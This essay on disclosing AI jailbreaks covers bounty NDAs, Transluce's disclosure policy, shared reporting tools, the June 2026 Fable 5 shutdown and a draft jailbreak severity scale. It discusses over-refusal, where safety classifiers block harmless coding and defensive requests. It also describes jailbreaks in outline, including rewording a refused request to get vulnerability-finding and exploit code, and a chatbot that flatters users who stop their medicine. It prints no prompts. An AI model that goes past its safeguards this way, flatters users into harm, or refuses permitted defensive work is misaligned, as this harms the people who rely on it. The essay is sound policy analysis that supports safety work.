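### What does a confidentiality agreement protect?

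Companies have a good reason to want confidentiality until they have fixed a jailbreak. Bounty participants may also see non-public information, such as Anthropic's test questions and details of its classifiers. If the questions leaked, a later participant could look for prompts that worked only on those questions, and the test would no longer show whether a jailbreak was universal.

These reasons mostly justify a temporary agreement. Once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, there is much less to protect, but Anthropic's restriction remains in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that old jailbreaks often work on new models with little change, which is a good reason to withhold the prompt for longer. But the public can learn that a safeguard failed, and how long the developer took to fix it, without seeing the prompt.

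A permanent NDA also removes the pressure of a publication deadline. The developer can fix the problem slowly, or not at all, and the researcher can't say so. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

The agreements may also prevent researchers from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that neither biology bounty clearly permits a researcher to report a jailbreak to a second developer whose models are also vulnerable to it. A researcher who signs with OpenAI might then be unable to tell Google about a prompt that works on both companies' chatbots. She would do better to warn every other affected company before she signs.

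Anthropic's software bounty rules are better on this point, but still confusing. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but it also asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. These rules can seem to conflict for a jailbreak, because the same prompt may appear in the reports to both companies, whereas reports about ordinary software are usually separate. The researcher could probably satisfy both rules by showing the other company that the prompt works on its model, without mentioning Anthropic.

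Some people refuse to take part. On the forum Hacker News, critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One person who worked on related topics wrote that signing the NDA was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled testers stay away, but the developer loses the help of any who do. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market.

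Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a sensible compromise. An NDA would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. Companies would lose very little protection against misuse, but some control over bad publicity.

### A tester's own rules

Researchers can also set their own terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted the first version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on August 27, 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

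To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Transluce puts ordinary software flaws in this category, along with a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and those that expose dangerous hacking or biology capabilities.

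Transluce will generally tell the affected developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, it will generally publish within 60 days of that notice, unless both sides agree to wait because the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. That limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90. If Transluce thinks the same flaw affects other systems, it may warn their developers as well. It is unclear whether the biology bounties allow this.

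For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If early publication would help people choose a safer product and be of little use to attackers, Transluce has no strong reason to wait.

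The policy allows several exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold hazardous information, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon, especially if nobody can fix the flaw because the model is open-weight.
- It may keep back some of its attack prompts to test whether a fix really works.
- It may give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
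- It may sign an NDA to get special access to a system, and then has to follow that agreement where it conflicts with the policy.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

Suppose Transluce finds 40 prompts, all based on one universal jailbreak, that get a hosted chatbot to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer can retrain its safety classifier, so this is a security vulnerability. Transluce notifies the developer on September 1, which makes October 31 the normal limit for publication under the rules. It sends the developer 30 of the prompts and withholds the other ten. If seven of those ten still work after the developer announces a fix, the developer has probably blocked particular wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

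If the company asks for two more weeks because it is testing a better classifier, Transluce can agree. If the company never replies, Transluce can publish on October 31 but would still leave out the prompts and the chatbot's answers. Readers would learn that the safeguard fails, roughly how, and that the company didn't respond.

If the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, there may be no feasible fix, so it would fail one of Transluce's conditions for a security vulnerability, even though Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of one. In practice, the exception for hazardous information would probably lead to the same result, with a public warning and no working prompts. The definition would still be worth correcting, since evaluators who copy the policy may read it less generously.

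For the second finding, suppose a companion chatbot often praises users who decide to stop taking prescribed medicine. Criminals gain nothing from learning about this behavioural flaw, while users and their families could protect themselves immediately. Transluce would have good reason to publish quickly, perhaps after a few days' notice for the developer to check the facts. If the developer could fix the problem overnight by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, notice would be more useful, but a 60-day wait would still be hard to justify.

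The exception for uncooperative developers is the most debatable. It gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbour, and it spares researchers from having to warn a company that might threaten them. But the company's users also suffer if nobody tells it about a dangerous jailbreak. Transluce could instead report the jailbreak through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which would warn the company without the researchers having to deal with it directly.

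Transluce wrote its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. As Transluce describes it, the requirement does not set a particular deadline, so the 60 days appear to be Transluce's own choice. Developers can learn an evaluator's rules from the published policy before testing starts, and outsiders can check later whether the evaluator followed them.

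### Could one report reach everyone?

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models currently has to repeat much of the reporting work for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed.

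Some evidence is illegal to possess, whatever the researcher's intentions. If a jailbreak makes a model produce sexual images of children, the researcher could break the law by saving one or attaching it to a report. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues complained that reporting channels weren't compatible. For FLARE-AI they later built an open-source form that produces one standard report for many recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had people who test AI systems try the form on real flaws they had found. In the final version, the researcher answers a few questions to classify the problem, then sees only the fields that apply. The form has 17 to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The researcher can download the report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, coordinators and public registries.

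The tool was released in July 2026 and can route a report directly into the coordination process at CERT/CC, which handled two jailbreaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all worked with the FLARE-AI team. Google's Mark Jaycox, who had helped explain why Google wouldn't pay for jailbreaks, is a co-author of the paper. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage. It also still depends on developers choosing to respond, so a better form would not by itself have got Barton-Cooper an answer from SpaceXAI.

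Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, suggested that developers publish a detailed statement of what each model is for and what it should and shouldn't do. People could then report behaviour that fell outside this statement as a flaw. An automated system would help reproduce the reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes between the developer and the person reporting it. The statement would expand to cover common uses that the developer hadn't foreseen.

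For example, suppose a company states that its chatbot won't help anyone make biological weapons, then dismisses a jailbreak as an ordinary mistake. The researcher could appeal to the panel, which would compare the chatbot's answers with the company's statement. Software security has a similar arrangement for its public catalogue of flaws, where the nonprofit MITRE can hear disputes that a smaller organisation hasn't resolved. When they published, Cattell and colleagues had planned a pilot but not run it. A panel would also need experts who could judge dangerous answers, and money to pay them.

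Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing-house to do all of this for jailbreaks. It would work in four stages:

1. It checks the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and accepts reports all year.
2. It grades each jailbreak against a common set of rules, with outside specialists checking any answers that look dangerous.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited embargo.
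4. When the embargo ends, it pays the researcher, helps her to publish and releases figures on how quickly each company fixed its models.

No such clearing-house exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share information, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they do.

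They also want participating companies to fund the clearing-house's bounties, but they don't explain who would pay its staff. If the companies also paid the staff, they might press the clearing-house to grade jailbreaks leniently or extend embargoes. If funding were voluntary, a company that refused to join would still benefit whenever the clearing-house warned it about a jailbreak, and withholding the warning would hurt that company's users. Paying the staff with public money and funding the bounties through compulsory contributions from large developers would avoid most of these problems, but it would require legislation.

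## What did the Fable 5 episode of June 2026 change?

In June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable AI models offline over a jailbreak report that hardly anyone had read. There was no clearing-house to examine the report, and the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak, so the developer and the government judged it separately and reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards to block dangerous uses. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended on how well those safeguards worked.

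On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concerns himself and that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

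Sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

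On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

None of this resembled coordinated disclosure. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Even if Anthropic heard first, it had three days at most, less than Project Zero allows for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. With a 90-minute deadline, it could withdraw the model or refuse, but had no time to fix anything.

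### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

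Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible jailbreak. The proof rules out perfection as a standard but doesn't establish what the standard should be, because it doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining jailbreaks are or how long an attacker would need to find one.

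Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer, read the report after Anthropic showed it to her privately. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report did not show a bypass. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work on code whose flaws were either already known or planted by the researchers.

Her own account makes the denial hard to accept literally. Fable 5 refused a direct request and then did much of the same work when the researchers worded it differently, which is what people normally mean by a jailbreak. Her better argument is that the model shouldn't have refused at all, because defenders need this help every day. She called the resulting code scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic called it a demonstration of an exploit. Both descriptions could be right, since a program that checks whether a flaw is gone often has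 to try to exploit it. But Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5 should block, so the safeguards probably partly failed, even if the result was harmless.

The government didn't explain its reasons in the order, but officials and advisers gave several afterwards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said a partner trusted by both sides had got past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could not reasonably dismiss a way of reaching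 those abilities as unimportant.

Other officials objected to how Anthropic had reacted. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing it as isolated.

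Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have justified acting very quickly, but Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

The government's position was more reasonable than the comparison with weaker models suggests. Testing a model on known and planted flaws makes sense because the researchers can check its answers. But such a test shows only that the model will do this kind of work, and doesn't show how difficult a flaw it can find. A weaker model might find the same easy flaws but miss harder ones that Fable 5 could find with the same prompting, and officials deciding on a Friday afternoon couldn't rule that out.

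Officials also had grounds to doubt the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had disclosed this itself in the document describing the model. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. If so, officials had already accepted some risk of jailbreaks and needed to explain why this one was different.

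Based on what is now public, the jailbreak was probably minor. Government testers would have answered the main question by trying the same method on harder flaws during a pause of a few days, with much less disruption than a worldwide shutdown.

### What could outsiders check?

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She is well qualified, but Anthropic had chosen her, and her reading alone can't settle the dispute. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for the government to "Free Fable". By Moussouris's account, her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the model back but weak evidence about the jailbreak.

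The secrecy also left people to guess at the administration's motives. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Senator Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order. Sacks denied that the two were connected. With the full results, readers could at least have judged whether the stated reason was a good one.

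The method became public within days, but the evidence stayed private. Anthropic and Moussouris both described roughly what the researchers had asked the model to do, presumably because they thought it harmless. Jailbreak papers usually do the reverse, reporting results and withholding the prompts. Outsiders still couldn't test the method on Fable 5, because Anthropic had taken the model offline, and by the time it returned, a new classifier was blocking the method.

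The companies could have released much more without helping attackers. For example, a table of verdicts for each model and flaw would have let readers check Anthropic's claim about weaker models, which currently rests on a list of model names. Anthropic's first statement didn't mention the exploit code, so anyone relying on it had an incomplete account until June 30.

Government testers could have published results too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old version is awkward for the department, which had banned the model, but Anthropic is the public's only source for it.

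CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for such reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on models from several companies and decide what the public could safely be told. Trying variants would have addressed the biggest unknown in June. But both bodies answer to the administration that issued the order, so publishing the results would give outsiders more reason to trust the process.

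### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Both claims apply to one known technique, and Anthropic hasn't published a result for an attacker who adapts to the new classifier.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so a user may get much the same answer from it. If weaker models really can find these flaws, the fix did little to reduce the danger from this technique, though it may do more to prevent someone from extending the technique to flaws that are harder to find.

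The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a drawback Anthropic admits but does not quantify. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that margin was wider than for any earlier model. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for recent papers on jailbreaks, and the service switched him to Opus 4.8.

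Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that the behaviour could be fixed, at least for the exact technique, but the company concedes that the fix made the model worse for defenders. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries keep working. Without the rate of false alarms before and after the fix, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its benefits outweigh the harm to defenders.

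The government's role also changed. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share its fixes for independent testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this a licensing regime in practice.

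A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the government to hear about it. This could get dangerous flaws fixed sooner, but it also makes reporting riskier for everyone. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Independent researchers might also hesitate to report a minor finding if doing so could take a product away from millions of people. And any company that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model now knows how much it could hurt that competitor by telling the government.

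### A scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft when Fable 5 returned. It also opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

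The scale has four axes. Two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and two describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
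| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

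The assessor may raise the computed level but can't lower it. She may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from reducing a high score at the last step. It has much less effect on the first step, where a company can end the whole assessment by scoring the capability gain as zero. The draft doesn't make clear whether anyone may then raise the level.

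According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, so the assessor would have scored the other three axes too. If the technique found only that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have looked modest. The assessor could then have raised the level, because the draft lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

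Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and the model finds Log4Shell again. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but everyone else's tools have improved.

Amazon's report would probably get the same treatment. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in it, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't matter. If the same prompting would have uncovered harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the gain is above zero and the level could be much higher. Both sides could have used the scale in June to identify which experiment to run, though it would not have settled their argument. It would also have helped them compare the case with other jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that would score far higher for breadth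 and that later got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Who runs that experiment matters as much as the formula. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer an independent security organisation to take it over. It suggests a project at OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security standards. The writer discloses that he is a founding member of that project, but his argument is sound. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join in, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

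Resilient Cyber also warns against treating a severity score as a measure of risk. Software security has used such a score, CVSS, for nearly two decades. Many organisations relied on it to decide what to fix first, although it doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or what the affected system does. Similarly, the CJS scale would give the same score to a jailbreak in a customer-service chatbot and to the same jailbreak in an agent that can change a company's live systems, where it is far more dangerous.

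### Publishing a jailbreak raises its score

The discoverability axis makes a jailbreak's severity depend partly on a researcher's decision about disclosure. If she finds a technique that takes months of specialist work and tells only the developer, it scores zero on this axis. If she posts it online the next day, it gets the full score, which may move the jailbreak up a level even though the model hasn't changed.

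This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, because a public jailbreak is more urgent, but it works badly as a way of rewarding researchers. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds, and promises to begin deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A researcher who keeps her finding private may therefore wait longer for a fix than one who publishes, and may also get a lower score. Anthropic's hacking programme pays nothing, so money doesn't add to the problem yet, but a bounty tied to the CJS level would.

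Developers have the opposite incentive, because a confidentiality agreement keeps a jailbreak's score down and the low score makes the agreement look harmless. The score can also be too low, because a researcher's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same technique. The draft gives a zero to techniques that need months of work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. On a literal reading, a jailbreak that anyone could find in an afternoon might get a zero because the first finder kept quiet, although another rule gives the full score to anything so easy to find.

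Assessors could avoid most of this by publishing two figures, one for technical severity and one for current urgency. Deadlines for fixes could depend on both, while credit and any payment should depend only on severity. Assessors could also adopt the distinction in CNAS's proposed scale between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt. A researcher who described how her jailbreak worked but withheld the wording would then get some recognition for her restraint.

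Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft, and no revised version appears to have come out since July. These problems would be easy to correct now, before other companies base their bounties on it.

### Pliny the Liberator

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch in June. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a true jailbreak because it hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against help with hacking and biological weapons. As with Amazon's report, the argument was partly about what "jailbreak" means. A severity score would have been more informative, because both sides would have had to discuss what the model had helped with.

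On July 24, Pliny reportedly withheld a jailbreak instead of publishing it. Under the draft scale, withholding it could keep the jailbreak's discoverability score at zero if an assessor regarded him as a trusted reporter or thought others would need months to find it. The draft doesn't define a trusted reporter, and the company that does the scoring might not trust someone known for announcing jailbreaks publicly.
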